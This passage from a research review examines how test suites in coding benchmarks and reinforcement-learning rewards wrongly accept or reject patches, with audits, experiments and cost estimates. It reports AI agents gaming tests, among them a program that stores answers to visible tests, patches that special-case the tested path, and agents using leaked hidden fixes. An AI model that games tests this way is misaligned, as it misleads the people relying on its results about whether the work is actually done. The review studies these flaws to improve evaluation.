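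Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 258 of the same 731 tasks (35 per cent) for overly strict tests alone, more than OpenAI found for all four problems together. The models may have applied a lower threshold, since 143 of the flagged tasks received the milder of the two failing grades. Aggarwal and Hu also had no SWE-bench Pro tasks that they knew to be sound, so they could not measure how often the models flagged sound tasks there.

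### Datacurve's audit and DeepSWE

Datacurve, a start-up, audited SWE-bench Pro in May 2026 when it released a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for about 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. The table shows how often the benchmarks' graders disagreed with the judge.

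| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepted a patch judged wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Grader rejected a patch judged correct | 24% | 1.1% |

VentureBeat's description leaves it unclear whether 24 per cent is a share of all runs or only of the runs with correct patches. Both this figure and the 8.5 per cent must be shares of all runs, because they add up to 32.5 per cent and the article puts the overall error rate at 32 per cent of runs. If 8.5 per cent were a share of the wrong patches and 24 per cent a share of the correct ones, the overall rate would be a weighted average of the two, somewhere between 8.5 and 24 per cent.

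The 8.5 and 24 per cent figures are shares of all runs, so in the formula they equal (1 − *p*)*a* and *pb*. The error rates *a* and *b* must be higher. Suppose that half of the runs passed the grader. Subtracting the incorrect patches that passed and adding the correct ones that were rejected puts the share of correct patches at 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5 per cent. Then *b* is 0.24 / 0.655, or 37 per cent, and *a* is 0.085 / 0.345, or 25 per cent. With those rates, a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as 3.9 points. If 40 or 60 per cent of runs had passed, it would appear as 3.8 or 3.4 points.

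These numbers depend on the judge's accuracy. A language model may accept a patch that looks right but has a fault that only a test would expose, which would inflate the 24 per cent. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting its own benchmark as more reliable. It published its tasks, the agents' runs and the grading software, so others can check the verdicts.

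OpenAI's later audit supports the general finding that SWE-bench Pro often rejects correct patches. But the audit's 30 per cent is a share of tasks and Datacurve's 32 per cent is a share of runs, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. People wrote the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from existing pull requests, and also wrote a grader for each one. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, these graders check observable behaviour instead of a specific implementation. Tests written for this purpose aren't shaped by the habits of a developer who was checking one particular fix.

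Hand-written graders can still contain mistakes. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of the benchmark's 113 reference solutions through its own grader. All of them failed at first because Kim's machine lacked software that the graders needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, and they failed again when run individually. Kim did not establish whether the cause was a faulty task, an unstable test or a change in the software environment. The check took under an hour and cost less than a dollar, and any benchmark's builders could run it before release.

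### Tests written by models

Language models write most of the strengthened tests in this field, so it matters how often these tests reject correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* measures this on 619 tasks from three benchmarks, with an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task. Twelve agents wrote tests for the issues, and the researchers ran each set of tests on the code before the fix, the reference patch, and all the correct and wrong patches for that task.

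Tests can meet three increasingly demanding standards. The first is to reproduce the issue, which means failing on the old code and passing with the reference patch. The second is to also classify most of the other patches correctly. The third is full validation, which requires tests to reproduce the issue, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. The table shows results for three of the agents' models.

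| Model | Issue reproduced | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Fully validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not given | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% |

The 9.21 per cent is the highest score of any agent, although its lead over Claude Opus 5 could be due to chance. The score is less bad than it sounds, because misjudging a single patch among more than 130 is enough to fail a task. A set of tests with a 99 per cent chance of judging each of 133 patches correctly, independently of the others, would judge them all correctly only 26 per cent of the time.

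The acceptance rate for correct patches is more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected more wrong patches than any other agent's, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. According to the formula, with *a* at about 0.11 and *b* at about 0.50, a benchmark graded with these tests would show a true gap of 10 points as 3.9. Claude Opus 5's tests caught slightly fewer wrong patches but would show the same gap as 5.3 points, so they would make the better grader.

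On the DeepSWE tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 97 per cent of wrong patches but accepted only 34 per cent of correct ones. A system that judged tests only by the wrong patches they reject would rate these tests as excellent.

These figures all depend on the benchmarks' official tests, which were used to label patches "correct" or "wrong". The researchers first removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to one implementation, including 270 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, but some doubtful labels remained.

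One remaining case comes from Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its settings listed several default addresses. An agent's test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject for getting the order wrong. It also required an error if the list was empty, so it rejected another patch that the official tests accept. The issue doesn't specify the order or how to handle an empty list. The agent's test was too strict about the empty list, but the official tests may be too strict about the order, in which case the patch they reject is correct.

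### False alarms from an imperfect reference

Copying expected results from the reference patch also causes false rejections. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) identify the causes of the six false alarms in the study of 638 Java patches mentioned earlier, *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*. The patches were attempts to fix bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from Java projects.

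The false alarms arose as follows:

- One test set a numerical tolerance to −1,397. A tolerance cannot sensibly be negative, but nothing in the code told the random test generator so.
- Two patches raised the right error from a different function.
- One patch computed a logarithm that differed from the expected value only in the 17th digit. The developers' version had looked the answer up in a table.
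- Two patches failed because of shortcomings in the developers' fix. One of them reported an invalid number that the developers' version silently ignored, so it was arguably the better patch.

Ye and colleagues report 6 false alarms among the 257 patches labelled correct, a rate of 2.3 per cent. But 160 of the 257 had the same code as the developers' fix, apart from comments and formatting, so they were very unlikely to fail. Another ten were actually wrong, as their original assessors agreed. That leaves 87 correct patches with different code, of which six failed, or 6.9 per cent. This rate is more useful for a benchmark, because the correct patches at risk of rejection are the ones that differ from the reference.

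This rate is still far below the false rejection rates of the agents' tests in *SWEPatchTest*. Many of the Java patches were small edits close to the developers' own, while an agent working on a whole repository can differ from the developers' patch in many more ways.

### How to check a new set of tests

*SWEPatchTest* shows that tests that reproduce the issue may still misjudge many other patches. Three further checks test specifically for false rejection.

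PROBE rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour. This method needs few resources and no human judgement, but it would not expose a test that requires an arbitrary result such as the string `"0-0-0"`.

Running a test against several independent correct solutions can reveal that it rejects valid patches, because the solutions make different choices. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, engineers validated each repair by blind re-implementation, in which a fresh solution has to pass the repaired tests. The release repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

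A few correct solutions may not be enough to reveal that a test rejects correct patches. If a test rejects one correct solution in five, there is about a one in three chance that five independent correct solutions will all pass it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It takes 14 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Solutions by the same model are rarely independent, so the number needed may be higher. Agents' patches that passed the original tests are a convenient source of solutions, but they exclude any correct solution that those tests rejected.

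When a new test fails a patch, a person has to decide whether the task's requirements justify the failure. SWE-ABS needed this step for 53 tasks even after an automatic review. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that AI agents had flagged.

People also misjudge patches and disagree about them. Three repair systems produced the same patch for one Defects4J bug. The researchers behind one system had called it correct, those behind another had called it wrong, and the third group could not decide. A panel of outside experts judged it wrong. Ye and colleagues then discussed it with two of the groups, and they agreed it was correct. Wu and colleagues cite a larger study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

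Reviewers therefore need the option of answering "uncertain", as Wang and colleagues did for most of the patches they inspected by hand. Benchmark builders can then leave out tests whose fairness nobody can establish. If reviewers must call every case "correct" or "wrong", some tests will grade patches by a reviewer's guess.

### Loosening tests that are too strict

Aggarwal and Hu tried to repair the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified automatically. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests only where they checked details that the task description doesn't specify, without showing it any agent's patch. A loosened test still had to fail on the old code and pass with both the reference patch and the patches that had passed the original test.

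The model produced acceptable repairs for 93 of 108 flagged tasks and left the rest unchanged. The researchers then ran the loosened tests on 2,186 patches from the 30 leading agents. These patches had originally failed only the tests for the issue itself, and 61 per cent of them now passed.

Some of these patches may be wrong, since loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original was fair. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. The loosened tests passed 29 per cent of the patches that had failed the original ones. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

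One repair also loosened a flagged task's test too much. The new test accepts any absolute file path that contains the name pylint, so a patch that used `/tmp/pylint` would pass although nothing in the issue supports that location. The three conditions could not prevent this because none of them requires a loosened test to reject any wrong patch. Running loosened tests on known wrong patches, such as the mutants from SWE-ABS or PROBE, would help catch this problem.

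If every newly accepted patch were correct, which is the upper limit, the 30 agents would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. PROBE's strengthened tests lowered scores by an average of 6.6 points, and those of SWE-ABS by 14.56. False acceptance and false rejection on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be similar in size, and their effects on the average score would partly cancel. Both errors shrink the gaps between models, however, so those effects would not cancel.

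Some strict tests will stay in use because nobody has repaired them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that leaderboards should publish the hidden requirements their tests assume, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a second score might barely distinguish the leading agents, because they already solve 88 per cent of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges did not flag. Much of the benchmark's apparent room for improvement therefore lies in tasks whose tests may be unfair.

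## Holding tests back from the solver and training against weak tests

A benchmark normally runs its tests once, on a finished patch. Many coding agents also run tests while they work, to choose among several patches or to revise one that fails. A test becomes weaker evidence of correctness when a solver uses it this way, because the solver can keep trying until an incorrect patch happens to pass.

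Suppose a test suite accepts one wrong patch in ten, and every patch the solver writes for a hard task is wrong. With one attempt, the chance of a false acceptance is 10 per cent. If the solver writes 20 independent patches and submits one that passes, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A second, equally weak suite that the solver never ran would still accept the submitted patch only one time in ten, as long as the two suites have unrelated gaps.

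Revising a patch can have the same effect. Patch A ends the full refund a day early, so it fails a test that checks that `refund(100, 30)` returns 100. The correct fix is to change `<` to `<=`. But a solver that sees the failure could instead add a line at the top of the function that returns the full amount if `days` is exactly 30. The test would then pass, but refunds on day 30 would no longer reach the ledger.

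Researchers call it test overfitting when a patch passes the tests that guided it but fails independent ones. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published by Smith and colleagues in 2015, was an early controlled study of the problem that used small programs written by students. Wu and colleagues report that Smith's team guided the repairs with one set of tests and assessed them with another, developed independently. Repairs guided by stronger tests did better on the independent tests. Novice programmers' own patches overfitted too, and cutting patches down to the smallest working change did not solve the problem.

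### Dividing a specification between visible and hidden tests

Visible tests can show the solver what each requirement means, one at a time. For the refund function, they might check a payment on day 10, a payment on day 45 and the presence of a ledger entry. Hidden tests can then use the same requirements together, without adding new ones:

```python
def test_refunds_add_up():
    for days in (30, 45, 90):
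        refund(100, days)
    assert total_refunded() == 150
```

If the ledger starts empty, the total is 100 with patch A, 0 with patch B and 200 with patch C, so all three fail. Patch D passes if it adapts `total_refunded()` to its own ledger format. The special case for day 30 also fails, with a total of 50.

The results of hidden tests also have to stay hidden until the solver has chosen its final patch, because it can use even a pass or fail result to select among its attempts.

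Hidden tests and fixes often leak. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of AI agents, found that one public training environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback and another exposed the developers' fix through the repository's version history. *Arctic-SWE* measured the effect of such leaks in 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks. With access to the version history and the internet, the agent solved 39, but in 19 of the 60 attempts it obtained the fix or the tests from one of these sources. With both blocked, it solved 30.

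### Revising patches to pass AI-written tests

An agent working on a real issue usually has no test for it, so some systems write their own. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examined how far such tests can be trusted, using TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue. Neither tool had access to the hidden tests.

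If a patch failed the AI-written test, a model read the test and the logs and revised the patch, or occasionally the test, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how many patches passed the AI-written tests before and after this step, and how many of those failed the benchmark's own tests.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before revision | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
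| Passed after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Most of the additional passing patches that revision produced failed the hidden tests: 14 of 22 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 13 of 22 with GPT-4o. Revision may not be the only cause, since the first patch had failed on all of these tasks and they were probably harder than average. After allowing for patches that were already correct and patches that revision broke, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only five more tasks with revision.

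One task concerns how Django's admin pages display stored JSON data. The AI-written test checked a single valid value. The revised patch displays that value correctly but shows an empty placeholder for any value that cannot be converted to JSON. The hidden test requires such a value to appear as ordinary Python text.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the text of the AI-written test and giving the model only a pass or fail result. Fewer revised patches then passed that test, but 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 18 still failed the hidden tests. When they also removed the other debugging information, 8 of 14 failed. These numbers are too small to rank the settings, but at least half of the revised patches were incorrect in every setting.

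In a final experiment, the model could see the benchmark's real tests for the issue. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 223 patches passed those tests, but 13 of them broke something else that the project's older tests checked. With GPT-4o, 22 of 194 did.

The study doesn't separate wrong patches from correct ones that the hidden tests reject. OpenAI's audit found many overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, so some of the 50 and 58 patches in the first comparison may be correct.

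### Building whole programs against visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that separates tests of single features from tests of combined features. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser with about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each for one feature, which it can run as often as its budget allows. An average of 93 hidden tests then check the features in combination. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may need both in one query.

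Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

They ran about 2,000 experiments with Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode. Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the gap widened by 28 percentage points according to the abstract, or about 27 according to the main text.

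The 28-point figure describes the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, not the average run. Code size also explains only a small part of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some of the longest tasks have few hidden tests. One database task has 11, so each failure adds nine points to the gap.

One run on the C compiler task shows how choosing by visible score can go wrong. The agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of them and none of the hidden tests. The search procedure kept the table because its visible score was higher.

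Such deliberate shortcuts were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but some of it would exist even if no agent had seen a visible test, since combinations of features are harder to get right. They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and with a different test suite. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. With one search method, the agents that worked against the visible tests had a median gap of 55 points on the same task. The supervised compiler mostly failed by accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares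 the same variable twice. The suite its developers used contains only valid programs.

Moving some combinations into the visible tests cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap on the C compiler by 25 points.

### Tests as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. For code, the reward is usually 1 if a program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several programs for the same task and compares them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the push that program *i* receives is

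advantage*ᵢ* = *rᵢ* − average reward of the group

where *rᵢ* is its reward. If four of eight programs pass, each of the four gets +0.5 and each of the others −0.5. If one of the four is wrong, training reinforces it exactly as much as the three correct ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

Random grading errors do less harm than a gap in the tests. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict at random 15 per cent of the time. A correct program then gets an average reward of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.15, so training still favours the correct one. But a wrong program that the tests miss passes every time, so it gets the same average reward as a correct program, 1, however long training runs.

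Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites one study in which random errors of up to 15 per cent did little damage. In another study, on arithmetic tasks, researchers introduced systematic errors that let wrong answers pass. Depending on the pattern of the errors, the model stopped improving early or its performance collapsed.

### A preregistered experiment with small models

Zhang's own experiment, from July 2026, used the naturally occurring errors in a published test suite. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the results.

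The model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Zhang used GRPO to train two versions on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing EvalPlus's extra tests instead, about 105 per task. Zhang trained each version for 400 steps with five random seeds and kept everything else the same.

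Zhang compared the two versions on 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, and graded both with the extra tests. The version trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the limit for a small effect.

The weaker tests inflated the training scores. The version trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward, with no matching gain on the other tasks.

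A check that took little compute helped predict, before training, which tasks would most often reward incorrect programs. For each task, Zhang took 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. The correlation was 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty.

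During training, 2,821 programs earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang classified all of them using written rules and found that 1,342, or 47.57 per cent, were actually wrong. Because many came from the same few tasks, the margin of error is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 per cent. In most of the other cases, the extra tests were wrong or a correct program was too slow. In one task, for example, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution for the extra tests has a bug, so 48 of the 102 tests have the wrong expected answer. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 instead of 1.

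The experiment therefore compared tests that accept wrong programs with tests that sometimes reject correct ones. These false rejections may have offset part of any benefit from catching more errors, and the result cannot show what accurate tests would have achieved.

Training did not seem to teach the model new ways to exploit the tests. Wrong programs made up a steady share of the rewarded ones throughout, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found similar patterns:

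| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the advance check | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Truly wrong, among rewarded programs that failed the extra tests | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |

Zhang also trained new copies of the two additional models for 800 steps. The share of groups in which only wrong programs earned a reward did not grow. This is good evidence for DeepSeek-Coder, but a moderate increase could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

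The 0.20-point result is less reassuring than it looks. Training raised the scores of both versions by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a large share of the gain. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks where the advance check had found weak tests, the version trained on stronger tests led by 1.60 points, but Zhang had not planned that comparison, and the difference was reversed with DeepSeek-Coder. All the tasks were also short, while the gaps in SpecBench were largest on long ones.

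### Wrong patches in training sets

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for such errors in tasks built from real repositories. The first version, from June, reported that 25 to 28.5 per cent of the tasks it examined accepted at least one wrong patch. A revised version from November lowers both figures.

Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests and the start of the reference patch for each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and asked for patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 produced passing patches for 14 tasks (28.6 per cent), but for three of these, every passing patch was the reference fix or a trivial variation of it, which leaves 11 tasks (22.4 per cent). On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the model found passing patches for 4 of 16 tasks, though for two of the four, the patches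 may also have been the reference fix.

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more gaps. With this model, the tests for an average of 57.8 per cent of the 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. Such rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests, so reports should always name the attacker.

Not all of these patches are clearly wrong, because a different result can be harmless. Counting only tasks where the difference appears on an input that the issue describes lowers the rate to 8.2 per cent with Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent with Sonnet 5.5. The attacker was also trying to evade the tests, so even these rates do not measure how often an ordinary solver's patch is wrong.

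Rajan's check of existing training data is more useful for that. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, had trained it on examples of agents solving tasks, keeping only those whose patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix, and 169 (19.4 per cent) behaved differently from it on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 wrong, or 6.9 per cent of the 873. Reviews by two models put the rate between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent, but no person checked the verdicts.

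One of the wrong patches contains a special case for the exact path the test checks. Another, in login code, drops a check that the connection is secure.

### Results from larger models

Two studies from late 2026 trained somewhat larger models on repository tasks, and they disagree about whether catching more wrong patches helps.

*Arctic-SWE* reports that training against stronger tests produced a better model. Its researchers selected tasks where an AI agent had written a plausible but wrong patch that passed the tests, and strengthened those tests. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. After 200 steps, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1 per cent of a held-out set from SWE-bench Verified, while the other had not passed 55.5 per cent by step 350. Training looked less successful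 with the stronger tests, since the model had mastered 29.0 per cent of its training tasks by step 250, compared with 40.9 per cent under the original tests.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, another training collection, with three random seeds. About a quarter of the patches that passed these tasks' tests were wrong. New tests for 143 of the tasks caught roughly a quarter of the wrong patches. Training with the new tests lowered the score by 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and raised it by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between seeds.

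The model hardly adapted to the new tests either. Its reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower, but the reward fell by about as much when the researchers ran the same tests on patches from the model trained without them.

Differences in how much the studies strengthened their tests could explain much of the disagreement. In *Arctic-SWE*, every task had a known gap and stronger tests, while in the SWE-Gym study most tasks kept their old tests and most wrong patches still earned a reward. Chance may also play a part, since *Arctic-SWE* mostly compares single runs. In the SWE-Gym study, scores on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of one to two points across runs that differed only in seed. I think the *Arctic-SWE* effect is probably real but smaller than a single pair of runs suggests.

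Both studies graded the trained models with the benchmarks' original tests, which accept some wrong patches. A model that had learned to write fewer such patches would not score higher for it, so the SWE-Gym study could have missed such a benefit.

Fixing the opposite error, where tests reject correct patches, had a clearer effect there. Zhang and colleagues found that 55 per cent of the SWE-Gym tasks they assessed had such a test. They removed most of these tasks and repaired others by adding the missing requirement to the description. A model trained on 512 of the remaining tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than one trained on an equally difficult set of the original tasks.

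In one of the flawed tasks, the model has to make the data library pandas warn users about an outdated kind of input. The issue doesn't include the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the developers' sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. Training therefore rewarded the model for guessing or remembering the sentence.

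Many training pipelines drop tasks that the model never solves. In the original set, 74 per cent of these tasks had a test that rejected correct patches, but they did little harm, because a task on which every attempt fails produces no advantage under GRPO. Such tests do harm in tasks the model sometimes solves, like the pandas task, and this filter keeps those tasks. Replacing the never-solved tasks with others gave no higher average score on the two benchmarks than leaving them in.

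## What stronger tests cost and where to spend the effort

Stronger tests cost money in four ways, and a published price often covers only one of them.

| Cost | When it arises | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | once per task | model queries or a developer's time |
| Deciding what the right answer is | once per task, and again in every dispute | input validators, reference solutions, human judgment |
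| Checking that correct patches still pass | after every change to the tests | engineers who read tests, and extra solutions to run them on |
| Running the tests | for every submission | computing time |

Language models can now write tests with little human effort. People still do much of the deciding and checking, and the cost of running the tests grows with the number of submissions.

### Writing the tests

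Yu and colleagues compare the resources that SWE-ABS and the older UTBoost used on SWE-bench Verified. A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.

| | UTBoost | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 42,000 | 81,000 |
| Time per task | 12.3 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
| Model cost per task | $1.60 | $2.50 |
| Model cost for 500 tasks | $800 | $1,250 |
| Tasks strengthened | 10 | 251 |
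| Cost per strengthened task | $80.00 | $4.98 |

The comparison disadvantages UTBoost because it counts only tasks where the new tests reject a patch from later agents. With the 26 tasks that UTBoost itself reports, the cost would be about $31 per task, still six times the SWE-ABS figure.

The $4.98 excludes the manual inspection of all 500 tasks and the corrections to 53 of them, because it covers only model use. Without those 53 tasks, the model cost per strengthened task would have been $6.07. If an engineer earning $50 an hour needed ten minutes per task, the inspection would cost about $4,200, more than three times the model cost, and would raise the total per strengthened task to about $22.

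A cheaper model saves little by comparison. With the open model GLM-4.7, SWE-ABS cost about $2.10 per task.

Some systems attack each submission separately instead of writing one set of tests per task. *Beyond Problem Solving* presents UOJ-Bench, a benchmark that measures, among other things, how well models find hidden bugs in programs that people submitted to the Universal Online Judge, a contest platform. With one attempt, even the strongest models missed the error in more than half of the incorrect submissions. More computation helped a great deal but cost too much for large-scale use. Xie and colleagues, citing UOJ-Bench's cost analysis, report that attacking submissions one by one costs $100,000 a year.

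A shared set of inputs, like the 50 per problem that agents wrote for the AtCoder audit, can be reused on every later submission. If an attack on one program cost $0.50 and a shared set cost $5, the shared set would be cheaper from the eleventh submission on. Separate attacks make more sense when only a few submissions matter, such as the top entries on a leaderboard. Any input that makes a program fail can then be added to the shared set.

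Letting a model run its own code can help more than asking it again. Xie and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro write up to 50 inputs per problem and measured how many of 62 wrong programs those inputs caught. Inputs written in a single reply, without running any code, caught 66.5 per cent on average. Mixing inputs from four separate replies raised this to 79.0 per cent. When the model worked as an agent that could run and revise its code, its inputs caught 90.3 per cent. The researchers did not equalise spending, so the agent may also have cost more.

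### Deciding what the right answer is

A lot of work can remain even when the problem statements, test data and reference solutions already exist. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) set up 39 problems from USACO, an American programming competition, so that models could try to break submissions with inputs of their own. USACO's release has no input validators, so every problem needed one. A standard comparison with the expected output was enough for 33 problems, but the other six needed custom checkers. In one of the six, a solution must find the smallest number of attacks that destroys every target. The checker confirms the number, replays the submitted attacks and verifies that no target has any health left.

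Adding a few reference solutions helps, but the benefit of each extra one soon shrinks. In the AtCoder audit, a single reference solution would have confirmed only 92.5 per cent of the 589 failures, while three would have confirmed as many as all eight did. Comparing the outputs with those of many more accepted programs was more useful and prevented 123 wrong verdicts.

A repository task rarely has even a second solution, so a person has to settle the cases that the issue leaves open.

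### Checking that correct patches still pass

OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench Verified and its audit of SWE-bench Pro indicate how much human work this takes. The last column is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of engineers who looked at each one.

| Review | Tasks | Engineers per task | Individual reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 |
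| Audit of SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 | at least 6 | at least 828 |
| Audit of SWE-bench Pro, 2026 | 286 | 5 | 1,430 |

Having five engineers review each of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro would have required 3,655 reviews. The automated filter reduced that work by about 60 per cent, but it could have missed flaws in the tasks it did not flag for review.

OpenAI does not say what these reviews cost. It also recommends benchmarks in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions, which it calls "resource-intensive" without giving a figure. The 404 hours of review for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* come to about 50 minutes for each of the 480 tasks repaired or discarded in that release. At $50 an hour, that would be $42 per task, about 17 times what SWE-ABS spent on model queries.

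Mechanical checks should therefore come first. Kim, for example, ran the DeepSWE reference solutions through their own graders for less than a dollar. An engineer who starts by reading the tests may spend an hour on a task that such a run would have flagged in seconds.

### Running fewer tests

Liu and colleagues measured pass@*k* by grading 200 programs for each of the 164 tasks in HumanEval+, which takes up to 25 million test runs for one model at one setting. Many of those runs are redundant because several tests catch the same wrong programs.

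Choosing which tests to keep is a covering problem. The aim is to find the smallest set of tests that still catches every wrong patch the full set catches. Suppose that five tests catch six wrong patches between them:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 | Patch 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Test 2 | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Test 3 | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Test 4 | | | | | | ✓ |
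| Test 5 | ✓ | | | | | ✓ |

The usual method is greedy: it repeatedly keeps the test that catches the most patches not yet caught.

1. Test 1 catches three patches, more than any other test, so it stays.
2. Patches 4, 5 and 6 remain. Test 3 catches two of them and every other test catches one, so test 3 stays.
3. Only patch 6 remains. Tests 4 and 5 both catch it, and the method keeps test 4 because it comes first in the list.

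Tests 1, 3 and 4 now catch all six patches. No smaller set could, because only test 1 catches patch 2, only test 3 catches patch 5, and neither catches patch 6.

The greedy method does not always find the smallest set. If one test caught patches 1 to 4, another caught 1, 2 and 5, and a third caught 3, 4 and 6, it would pick the first test and then need both of the others to cover patches 5 and 6, even though those two catch all six patches on their own. But finding the smallest set can take far too long when there are thousands of tests, and a few extra tests do little harm.

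Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ from an average of 764.1 tests per task to 16.1, a 47-fold reduction. The smaller set had to cover the same branches of the reference solution, kill the same mutants and catch the same wrong programs from language models.

A reduced set of tests is sure to catch only the errors that guided its selection. To measure how much worse it catches new errors, Liu and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose tests using the other models' programs, and graded the left-out model with those tests. The table shows GPT-4's score under different selection requirements.

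| Tests | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Reduced, same branches | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Reduced, same mutants killed | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Reduced, same wrong programs caught | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Reduced, all three requirements | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

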